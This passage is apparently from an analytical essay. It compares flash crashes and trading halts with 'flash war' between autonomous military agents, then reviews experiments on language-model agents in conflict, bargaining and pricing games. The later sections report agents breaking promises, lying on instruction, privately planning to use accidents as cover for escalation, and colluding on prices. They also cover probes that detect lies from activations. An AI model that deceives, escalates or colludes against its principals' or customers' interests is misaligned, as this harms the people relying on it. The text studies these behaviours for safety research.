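At 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. CME Group later testified that sales of 1,100 contracts had pushed the price down by 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, which had been 0.25 points for most of that hour, jumped to 6.5.

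The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. The pause is meant to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop. The fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the pause began, so the price began to recover before the program had finished selling.

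The pause did not protect individual shares, which traded on other markets. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, report that after the E-mini had reopened, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. CME Group (2010) responded to the official report by urging regulators to adopt uniform rules for every market.

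### The same rules as the day before

The crash did not require any fast trader to become more aggressive. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and measured how their holdings moved with the price, second by second, on the three earlier days. They found no significant change in that relationship as prices collapsed on 6 May. Slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day but much less often, did change their behaviour.

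The difference that day was the size of the order. The 16 fast accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500, so they could absorb only a small part of the 75,000-contract sale. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had accumulated, and the price dropped further.

This shows a weakness in the earlier arithmetic, which treated *a* × *b* as a constant. In a market, the product seems to stay below one while someone can still absorb a shock, and to rise above one when no one can. A's and B's systems could therefore handle a hundred small incidents without spiralling and still spiral in a large one.

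Studies of London share trading are also mixed. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) summarises two by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator. One found that during sharp falls that triggered a trading halt, high-frequency firms as a group bought while large investment banks sold heavily. The other found that in smaller flash events, fast firms first traded against the price movement and then joined it. So fast systems often dampen a disturbance, up to a limit that nobody may know in advance, and the evidence does not show that they generally escalate it.

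Aldrich and colleagues built a simulation in which the chance of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders to slower investors who trade on what an asset is worth. In their account, prices can diverge from an asset's value for short periods once the slower investors have left. The disputed line has no slower participants for the first forty seconds.

### An unsettled dispute about causes

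Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation had not convinced everyone in the business. In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, which left the fund dependent on the few buyers in one market.

In 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Treasury & Risk (2015) reported that James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, said investigators had the entire order book but did not look for spoofing. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders on the day of the crash.

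Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and found that large orders far from the current price had little or no relationship with later price movements. His program had also cancelled its orders by 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest fall began. Their analysis supports the official account of a large sale in an already nervous market.

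Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the five-second pause caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that follows the same index had been arriving later and later, so traders were seeing stale prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports were labelled as delayed, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The label may have helped traders work out which prices to trust. If so, it explains part of the recovery usually attributed to the pause. They call this idea preliminary and add that the pause may have been necessary before the data could be corrected.

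### When pauses spread the trouble

On 7 October 2016, shortly after midnight in London, the pound fell by nearly 10 per cent against the dollar in about 40 seconds. Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, estimate that the visible sell orders could explain a fall of 1 to 3 per cent. Most of the drop therefore needs another explanation.

One possible explanation is the automatic pause in sterling futures trading. The much larger market in the currency itself stayed open, but some dealers are thought to use the futures price as a guide when setting their own prices, so the pause may have led them to withdraw. Noss and colleagues say it is difficult to know how much weight this explanation deserves.

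The BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report for central banks, found several causes, including the quiet time of day and automatic selling by holders of options. The press release adds that the staff on duty, who had less expertise in which algorithms suited the conditions, appear to have amplified the fall. A's watch officer could likewise be on duty at second 40 without being the person who best understands the software.

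Schroeder and colleagues describe how a loss of information can spread between linked markets. When few people trade an asset, dealers in a related asset learn less from its price and become more cautious. Trading in the related asset then falls too, which worsens the problem in the first market. They found evidence of this loop between the currency market and private contracts to exchange pounds and dollars at a later date. Trading between dealers, normally 61 per cent of transactions, fell to 2 per cent.

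A military pause could have the same fault. If A's patrol freezes and stops broadcasting its position while B's coastal radars and missile battery keep running, B's system loses the data it used to judge A's intentions and might raise its alert level. A freeze therefore has to cover every system that could react to it, and frozen systems should keep transmitting.

Too many separate pauses can cause a similar problem. On 24 August 2015, when American share prices fell steeply, exchanges paused individual shares and exchange-traded funds more than 1,200 times, according to a press count in Bourgaize Murray's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday*. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of assets that investors can buy and sell like a single share. An SEC memo cites an analysis in which 50 of these funds paused more than four times each, and one paused 11 times. When some of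 the shares in a basket are not trading, nobody can be sure what the basket is worth, so buyers hesitate.

An analyst quoted by Bourgaize Murray thought the breakers had done little to stop the decline. But a market-wide halt might not have been better. Markets Media quotes Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, on concerns that such a halt "would have exacerbated that particular volatility event".

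### The rush to act before a halt

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5 per cent move in a leading share index stopped trading for fifteen minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it reached the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators withdrew the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

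A common explanation is the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to act before a halt and so trigger it. Suppose the index is down 5 per cent, trading halts when it is down 7 per cent, and each large sale lowers it by 0.05 per cent. Forty sales will then trigger the halt. If a hundred investors want to sell at some point that week, each has a reason to be among the first forty, even those who would otherwise have waited a few days. By rushing to sell, they push the index down the remaining 2 per cent and trigger the halt.

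China's experience fits this explanation but does not prove it. Chinese shares were already under pressure that week, and nobody can know how far they would have fallen without the breaker. The narrow gap between the two limits probably made matters worse, because the first pause showed traders that the second was near.

Other halts seem to work better. The FCA's *Catching a falling knife* describes how a halt on the London Stock Exchange gives traders time to cool down and collects the available orders in an auction. The CME's pause worked similarly, and it was so short that anyone caught in it had little to lose.

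At the disputed line, the magnet effect would change how governments program their systems. If B's government knows that all forces will freeze after two moves each, it has a reason to launch interceptors on the first move instead of the second, and the freeze would then begin from a more dangerous position. The longer a freeze lasts, the more each side gains by moving before it starts. A five-second freeze would give B less reason to hurry, but A's official needs ten minutes to get ready. Returning all forces to their earlier positions afterwards would remove much of the gain from moving early, if both sides complied.

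### Orders as messages

Trading programs communicate, in a sense, through their orders, since each order shows other traders that somebody is willing to buy or sell at a certain price. An order near the current price is more informative than a message that commits its sender to nothing, because another trader may accept it at any moment and the sender must then make the trade. An order far from the current price costs almost nothing to display, and its sender can usually cancel it before anyone accepts it.

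Sarao's method relied on that difference. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, and moved them whenever the market moved. On the day of the crash it changed the orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 of the contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million, and made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the market.

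It is hard to say how many traders believed Sarao's false orders. Aldrich and colleagues found that distant orders barely predict prices, as the theory of cheap talk would predict. But the court ordered Sarao to give up about $12.9 million in gains from several years of manipulation, so some programs or people apparently responded to false orders.

Punishment has not ended spoofing. Banares (2025), in *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME*, reports a $200,000 penalty in a case where the alleged false orders outnumbered the genuine ones by five to one. Market regulators can at least inspect every order and fine the sender, though they took nearly five years to bring Sarao's case. If A sent a false "malfunction" signal, B would have no shared record to inspect and no court to complain to.

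Traders could still communicate during the five-second pause in 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that they could submit, change and cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute them. It then held an auction to find a starting price. Programs could therefore show which trades they were willing to make before any took place. Governments could copy this at the disputed line by freezing all movement while their systems kept exchanging signals or offers.

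The programs were not negotiating, because they only submitted prices under the exchange's rules and never proposed terms to one another. None of these crashes ended because algorithms struck a bargain or continued because a bargain failed. The evidence from these crashes supports well-designed pauses, but it doesn't test direct communication between the algorithms. Experiments with pricing software come closer to such a test, though the programs there serve firms that may gain from cooperating against their customers.

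### From flash crash to "flash war"

Paul Scharre and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law both use the term "flash war" to compare military conflict with fast trading. The comparison explains fairly well how a clash begins, since rules that look sensible can combine into a loop in both trading and war.

Horowitz points out that armed forces test their systems strictly, which is one reason for doubt. But trading firms also have strong reasons to test their software, because mistakes cost them money. And a firm can test its own program thoroughly without learning how it will behave alongside other firms' programs.

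The comparison is much weaker for how a clash ends. All E-mini trading passed through one company's computers, so CME could stop everyone at once. No trader could gain by ignoring the halt, because there was nobody to trade with. No common operator can stop both A and B, and if A's drones freeze, B may gain by continuing to move. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme share trades after the 2010 crash, but neither government could undo a missile strike.

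The sterling market is a closer match to a military clash in one respect, because no single company runs it and nobody could halt all of it. Sterling still recovered most of its loss within ten minutes. That weakens the case that only a halt could have ended the 2010 crash, and it might seem to suggest that a military clash would also die down on its own.

But markets have a source of recovery that the disputed line lacks. When a price falls too far, anyone with money can profit by buying, and the potential gain grows as the price falls further. As dealers withdrew from sterling, hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms stepped in. Schroeder and colleagues found them on at least one side of 98 per cent of the trading by volume, compared with 35 per cent in normal times. Nobody earns a similar reward for intervening between two missile batteries, and as the two sides come closer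 to firing, each may become more afraid of firing second.

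## Experiments with language models, with and without a channel

Trading programs can show each other little besides prices, whereas agents built on language models can exchange sentences. To test fairly directly whether talking calms or escalates a conflict, researchers can have two of these agents play the same conflict game many times, with a communication channel in only some games, and count how often they fight. However, the stakes are imaginary, and the agents' only information about their "governments" comes from a few paragraphs of instructions.

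### Fewer wars before anyone had read a message

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports the simplest test. Two agents decide in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The best outcome for each agent is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by mutual peace, then mutual attack, and last, doing nothing while the other attacks. Fearon's gunslingers face a similar choice. A game lasts at most ten periods, but the agents know only that the number is unknown.

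In the version with a channel, each agent could post a public message in every period. Messages were not binding, and the other agent could not read them until the next period. Each of four models played against a copy of itself in 20 games with the channel and 20 without it.

| Model | Wars in 20 games without a channel | Wars in 20 games with a channel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini | 18 | 10 |
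| GPT-5 Mini | 15 | 6 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 0 |
| All four (80 games) | 52 | 34 |

The overall war rate fell from 65 to 42.5 per cent. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini account for almost all of the fall. GPT-5 went to war nearly every time in either condition, and Sonnet never did.

Chupilkin attributes the fall in wars to signalling and trust, but their timing contradicts this. Without a channel, 51 of the 52 wars began in period 1. With one, 33 of the 34 did, before either agent had seen a message from the other. The whole difference of 18 wars arose in period 1, so nothing the agents said can explain it. Messages could also have prevented little later on, since 28 of the 29 games without a channel that got past period 1 stayed peaceful to the end.

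The fall is almost four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Something about having a channel must have changed the first move. Each agent may have expected a friendlier opponent, or the mention of messages in the instructions may have suggested that the exercise was about cooperation. Writing a public pledge alongside the move may also have made a model more likely to keep the pledge. Researchers could separate some of these explanations by telling agents about a channel that never delivers anything.

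If expectations caused the fall, A and B might gain something at the disputed line just by announcing a channel, at least until one of them caught the other lying. But if the wording of the instructions caused it, the result provides little evidence about real channels, and none about a guard system that runs on a table of rules.

With the channel, wars in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks barely changed, going from 25 to 27. Chupilkin infers that communication is especially good at stopping both sides from rushing to strike first. But the same pattern can arise if each agent simply becomes less likely to attack. If each attacks with a probability of 70 per cent, independently of the other, both attack in 49 per cent of games and exactly one does in 42 per cent. If the probability drops to 30 per cent, both attack in only 9 per cent of games, but exactly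 one still attacks in 42 per cent. The remaining one-sided attacks might still worry a government, because they leave the side that held back with the worst outcome.

One GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone who wanted to attack should announce it one period in advance, which would remove the fear of a surprise attack. But GPT-5 agents openly argued for attacking in almost half of their messages.

Chupilkin also ran two variations in which the agents could not communicate. With three agents instead of two, 81 per cent of games ended in war. When the agents were told that the game would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in period 1. The models often reasoned backwards that attacking is safest in the last period, so there is no point in waiting until then. The remedies for deadlock at the disputed line include promises and pauses that expire at a known moment, and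 an agent that reasons this way has a motive to move before they expire.

### Recovering from a misfire

Chupilkin's game has no faults like the one that starts the drone incident. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that reversed one action in ten at random. The agents knew that such accidents could happen, but not which of the opponent's moves were accidental. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. All the agents ran on one small model, Gemma-3-12B.

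"Neutral" agents, instructed only to maximise their own payoff, were more forgiving when they could exchange messages. After a round in which both agents had defected, such an agent returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.22 with messages and 0.09 without. If the probability is the same in every round, messages cut the average wait for an agent to cooperate again from about eleven rounds to between four and five.

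Two of the games show the difference. In a game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, as the theory of noisy games predicts, and by round 20 both had settled into permanent defection. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and from round 18 they mostly did.

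These messages arrived in time to affect later moves, so this is better evidence than Chupilkin's that their content can help. The improvement is still modest for a fast incident, because an agent with a 22 per cent chance of making peace passes up almost four opportunities in five. In the experiment, each missed opportunity means losing a few points, but at the disputed line, four more exchanges might include a missile launch.

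*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a much larger experiment without misfires. Four small models played 19,200 ten-round games. Some were prisoner's dilemmas, some were games of chicken, and in others the players' interests were closer. In half of the games, each agent wrote one sentence before every round and read the other's before moving.

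The researchers measured how often agents switched actions between rounds. Messages cut this rate from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. The largest drop, of 51.6 percentage points, came in the games of chicken, which most resemble the dispute between A and B. The researchers also varied the story around each game. When the story was about international relations, messages significantly reduced switching in 13 of 16 comparisons and increased it in none. All five significant increases came in stories about social life or teams.

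In this experiment, the agents mostly settled on cooperation. The share of rounds in which both cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and average payoffs rose too. Steadier behaviour alone would not show that the agents had become more peaceful, because two agents that attacked each other in every round would have a switching rate of zero.

Much of the effect comes from two models, Qwen and Granite, that behaved oddly without messages. They changed their action more than nine times in ten, even in games where one action was always best. A player's best move in those games doesn't depend on what the other player does, so messages cannot have helped by clearing up a misunderstanding. The two models may simply have tended not to repeat their last answer, a tendency that a rule table would not share. In the other two models, Gemma and Falcon, messages reduced switching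 by only 14.5 and 8.3 points.

Part of the effect also came from simply adding text to the prompt. Lorè and colleagues took decisions from finished games and replaced the partner's message with unrelated text. Compared with no message, the real message lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points and the unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, the unrelated text had about the same effect as the real message. As with Chupilkin's period-1 result, a difference between "channel" and "no channel" may not be due to communication, because any change to the prompt might have produced it.

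### Agreements that fail at the moment of action

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested something closer to bargaining over terms, which none of the previous games involves. Two agents buy from a shared stock of resources such as wood and stone to complete private projects. Each can send up to five messages before they place their orders simultaneously. If their combined order for any resource exceeds the supply, neither earns anything in that round. In the most competitive version, the best joint result is worth half of what the agents could earn if each had the stock to itself.

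In that version, agents avoided a clash over supplies in 69.5 per cent of rounds when they could talk, compared with 21.8 per cent when they could not. Their joint earnings were also higher when they could talk, at 63 per cent of the best possible rather than 18 per cent. The silent group played only four games in each condition, but the gap is large and appeared for all three models. The agents also read the messages before they acted, so the content could affect their choices.

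The result probably overstates the effect talk would have between A and B. If the agents clash over supplies, both lose the whole round, so each has a strong reason to be roughly honest about what it will order. In this respect they are more like two airliners on converging courses than two missile batteries. An agent could sometimes profit by taking more than it had promised, but only if the total stayed within the supply.

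Even when the agents talked, three in ten of the most competitive rounds ended in a clash. Across all versions, a language model that labelled the transcripts found a broken agreement in 41.7 per cent of the rounds with a clash. Some agents proposed a split, won their partner's consent and then worked out a new order without referring to their own proposal. Others switched to a more profitable order after the partner had accepted. The labels are approximate, because the labelling model agreed only moderately with human readers.

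Yao and colleagues also gave one pair of models a full description of both sides' projects. Mistaken beliefs about the partner's situation almost disappeared, falling from 37.5 to 1 per cent of rounds. The rate of broken agreements hardly changed, going from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent. More openness between A and B might therefore reduce mistaken beliefs without making either agent more likely to keep its agreements.

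If A's agent promised to stop jamming for a minute and then resumed after ten seconds, B's system would record a broken promise, but B could not tell whether the agent had forgotten it or broken it deliberately. A could reduce the risk of an accidental breach by having a simpler program, rather than the language model, enforce the pause. Once the agent had agreed to the pause, that program could block any order to jam until the minute was up.

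In the most competitive version, every pair of different models clashed less often than either model did with a copy of itself. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, clashed in 10.6 per cent of rounds when they bargained with each other, but in 22.7 and 30 per cent when they played copies of themselves. Rival governments would probably use different models, so experiments that match a model with itself may exaggerate the danger somewhat.

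An experiment by Madmoun, cited by Yao and colleagues, also gives some indirect support for fixed signals. A channel limited to a single word raised cooperation from zero to 48.3 per cent in a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but each fears being left to cooperate alone. A one-word message can dispel that fear if the players want the same thing, but it would be less useful in a game of chicken.

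### What a liar gains

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also created agents instructed to mislead their opponents for their own benefit. These agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1.1 per cent for neutral agents. They kept up the reassuring tone, and 89 per cent of their defections came with a false promise.

In the two-player game, a deceiver scored 1.69 points a round against a neutral agent, less than the 2.33 each that two neutral agents scored together. Victims soon stopped cooperating. The researchers then simulated populations in which higher-scoring types become more common. Deceivers died out when agents could exchange messages, but without messages a population made up entirely of deceivers was stable in 26 per cent of the simulations.

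This supports Sartori's view that the need for a good reputation can keep messages honest, but the effect depends on having many rounds and a choice of partners, and A has only one B to deal with. The deceiver still earned more than its neutral victim, which got 1.55 points a round, so a government that mainly wants to come out ahead of its rival might accept a poorer result for both.

A four-player game turned out very differently. Each agent could harvest apples or clean up the pollution that stops apples from growing, and a cleaner earned nothing in that round. When one deceiver joined three agents with instructions to be honest and fair, the channel helped only the deceiver:

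| Average points per round | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each of the other three | 2.14 | 1.38 |

In 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceiver had pledged to clean. The others responded to its assurances by cleaning more often. They could not punish it by refusing to clean, because that would have destroyed their own apples too. Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that a channel amplifies an agent's existing disposition, and that victims can correct for this only if they can withhold cooperation from the liar alone.

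Several states that all keep their drones out of a disputed strip would be in a similar position. If one promised restraint and cheated, the others could retaliate only by giving up a restraint that protects them too. A channel with many members would therefore need a way to penalize only the member that cheated.

The experiment also tested two ways to detect a lying agent. Before each move the agents wrote out private reasoning, and a simple program trained on that text could not identify which promises the deceiver meant to break. A second program used the model's activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer, and separated sincere promises from false ones perfectly. But only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere, and the deceiver was lying on instruction, so the method might not work on an agent that deceives for its own reasons. Even if it does work, B could not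 use it without access to the inside of A's model, though an outside inspector who certified both agents might be able to.

### Public signals and hidden moves

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put language models in charge of two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, mostly against each other. In each turn, a model publicly declared an intention and chose an action from a list of 30, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the declaration.

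Each leader saw the other's declaration only after both had acted, so a declaration could not help the other side avoid a clash in that turn, which is the purpose of A's out-of-control signal. A declaration could only build a reputation or support a threat about later turns.

The game also included accidents. When a leader took a nuclear-level step, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with a step one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, and that side could explain it in its next public statement or keep quiet.

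At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games, and the models' private notes include ways to exploit them. Claude wrote that its rival did not know about the accident, which might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear deployment. GPT-5.2 described a chance to appear willing to escalate unpredictably, and Gemini described a plan to use its new reputation for recklessness to secure territory. Payne does not present these notes as typical, but they undermine an assumption behind fixed signals, that a side with a genuine fault will want to report it. A's government could deal with this by having the patrol software send the out-of-control signal automatically, rather than leaving the choice to the agent.

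Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament. In one game GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in another it had chosen a series of strikes on military targets. The accidents turned both choices into attacks on cities.

Threats seldom made an opponent back down. The models issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated in the next turn after 27 per cent of them. Using tactical nuclear weapons worked even less often, though Payne gives the success rate as 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent in an appendix. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34, and their success rates were nearly the same.

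These figures cannot establish that a channel which carries threats makes matters worse. That would require comparing them with how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Even that comparison could be skewed, because leaders tend to issue threats when a crisis is already getting worse. Payne also ran no games without a channel, so the tournament shows how these models use a channel in a crisis, but not whether they would have fought less without one.

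The experiment shows how a model can exploit a good record. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its declarations 84 per cent of the time. At the levels where nuclear signalling and first nuclear use occur, its actions went beyond its declarations 70 per cent of the time. Opponents could see the last five turns of this record but failed to adjust. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of one game, then launched nuclear strikes near the deadline, when Gemini expected only a conventional attack. Sobel's theory of credibility predicts this kind of betrayal.

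Payne also concludes that credibility on both sides can speed up a war. When Claude played a copy of itself, both sides had high credibility, and the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 were equally credible and played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game, and the two games had different scenarios. The actions each side thought the other was willing to take probably mattered more than how sure it was of that judgment.

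### Where the escalation comes from

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. If language models are this aggressive by nature, giving them a channel will do little good, and nobody should put them in charge of a patrol.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) doubt that the models are to blame for escalation. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a wargame between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red received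 an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson describe three explanations. Payne attributes the tendency to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute it to the training text, which they think contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about stepping back. League and Dawson suspect that the structure of the game is responsible. They ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's, their set-up had no menu of moves and, at first, no assigned goals, and they acknowledge that they cannot say which difference mattered.

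Payne's rules favour escalation. Each turn, territory shifts towards the side that chose the more aggressive action, and a large enough lead wins the game. In one scenario, the players are told that whichever side strikes first will probably survive. Deadlines also had a strong effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

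Instructions can also make models escalate less. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues, in which five older models had all tended to escalate. The new study used one small model with little safety training. Asking it to think about de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent.

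However, the structure of the game cannot be the whole explanation. In Chupilkin's silent game, every model received the same rules and prompt, yet GPT-5 went to war in 19 of 20 games and Sonnet in none. Payne found a similar contrast in a scenario about alliances, where Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never fired a nuclear weapon. The game seems to determine how tempting escalation is, but models respond to that temptation very differently. The reason is still unknown, though the training text is one possibility.

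League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games to settle part of this, keeping the model and scenario fixed while varying whether players have assigned goals and whether they choose from a menu. The result would matter particularly for pre-authorised menus. If choosing from a list itself encourages escalation, a government might get an agent that escalates less by letting it describe its moves freely, but the government could no longer check those moves in advance.

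Every military agent that A and B deploy will have a goal in its instructions, and "hold the line" resembles the objective that led Red to escalate. A could also instruct its agent to look first for ways out of the incident, and the evidence suggests that this would help. But A cannot read B's instructions, and a restrained agent may lose to one with orders to win, as GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline that it played against another model in Payne's experiments.

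### What remains untested

None of these experiments put the agents under real time pressure. Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, but a model could spend unlimited time on each one. The leaders wrote about 780,000 words in 329 turns, or roughly 1,200 words each per turn. An agent that had to answer within two seconds would have to reason much more briefly. It might default to caution or to aggression, and these studies don't show which.

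The models tested are also weaker than today's best. Lorè and colleagues and Tirapongprasert and colleagues, who ran the most thorough comparisons with silence, used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, partly because researchers can examine their inner workings. Chupilkin, Payne and Yao and colleagues used stronger models, but newer ones have surpassed those too. A more capable agent would probably forget fewer of its own promises but might also lie better, and whether a channel helps could depend on which change has the larger effect.

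The experiments do not cover the drone incident's mixture of problems either. A proper test would include genuine faults and disguised attacks in the same games, and would compare silence with a short list of signals, a menu and open negotiation. It would also have to be large. In the earlier invented example, one incident in 100 led to shots and a channel halved that risk. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 4,700 incidents with the channel and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement. Chupilkin needed only 80 games in each condition because most of the silent ones ended in war. Lorè and colleagues played 19,200 games, which suggests that a test this large is feasible, at least for small models.

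Rivalry is the hardest condition to reproduce. In most of these games, one model played both sides, and in all of them a single team wrote the instructions for both. Real rivals would train their agents separately, on secret doctrine, and each would study the other's agent for weaknesses. If A built its agent on a publicly available model, B could download the same model and run thousands of practice conversations to find the wording most likely to make A's patrol withdraw.

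## Pricing software and bargaining agents: whose interests are served

Competing firms already run software against each other with real money at stake. Programs set prices for petrol and air tickets, and according to MIT Sloan (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use agents to bargain with suppliers. Such software may collude, which means that supposed rivals coordinate in ways that harm their principals or third parties. Collusion between pricing programs mostly harms customers, since the firms that own the programs profit, while collusion between bargaining agents may harm one of the principals.

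### High prices without a word

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied a simulated market that later researchers have reused. In the basic version, two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. Most buyers prefer the cheaper product, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. With the market scaled to 100 potential buyers, the demand formula gives these profits per period:

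| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would, $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| Firm 1 cuts to $1.66, firm 2 stays at $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

A firm that undercuts its rival gains about $7 in that period. If the rival then forces both firms back to the competitive price for one period, the first firm loses about $11. Even a short price war therefore makes undercutting unprofitable, as long as the firm expects one.

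The programs in this study used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Each kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price it could set, given the prices both firms had charged last time. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and updated the table with the result. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not send messages, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level.

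To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to the old level over several periods. The programs had learned to punish a price cut and then forgive it, like the repaired versions of tit-for-tat.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both adopted. If the software simply set better prices, isolated stations should have gained too, so weaker competition is a more likely explanation.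 But the inferred dates may be wrong, and the study does not show how the programs worked.

Critics doubt that Q-learning itself would cause much collusion in practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) summarises two of their objections, that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. A firm that changed its price every hour would take 57 years to complete 500,000 periods. With one incident a month, A and B would need almost 42,000 years. Both could train their systems in simulation instead, but each system would then learn to cooperate with a simulated rival rather than the real one.

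### Language models and price wars

Language models need no such training, so Fish and colleagues tested them in the same market. GPT-4 set the price for each of two firms over 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each agent received recent prices and its own sales figures, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions did not suggest cooperating or mention that the competitor was software. Across 42 runs, the agents quickly and consistently reached prices above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the paper reports the same result for GPT-5.2.

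Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices. In half of the runs, the instructions repeatedly stressed profit. In the other half, they mentioned risky experiments and noted that a lower price usually sells more. Agents given the profit wording charged substantially more, and their combined profits came close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily choose that wording without thinking of collusion.

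The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their notes mentioned a price war, but 221 of those leaned towards avoiding one. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers restarted runs from early points, replacing an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. Prices came out substantially higher, although agents seldom wrote such warnings unprompted.

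The 300 periods happen to match the number of exchanges in the ten-minute drone incident, so agents built on language models might have time to settle into mutual restraint within a single incident. But pricing agents can experiment in the early periods at a cost of a few dollars, whereas A's missile battery was ready to fire after three exchanges. Using punishment to keep the peace is also riskier in a military incident. Firms can raise prices again after a price war, but a military punishment may destroy something or trigger a larger response.

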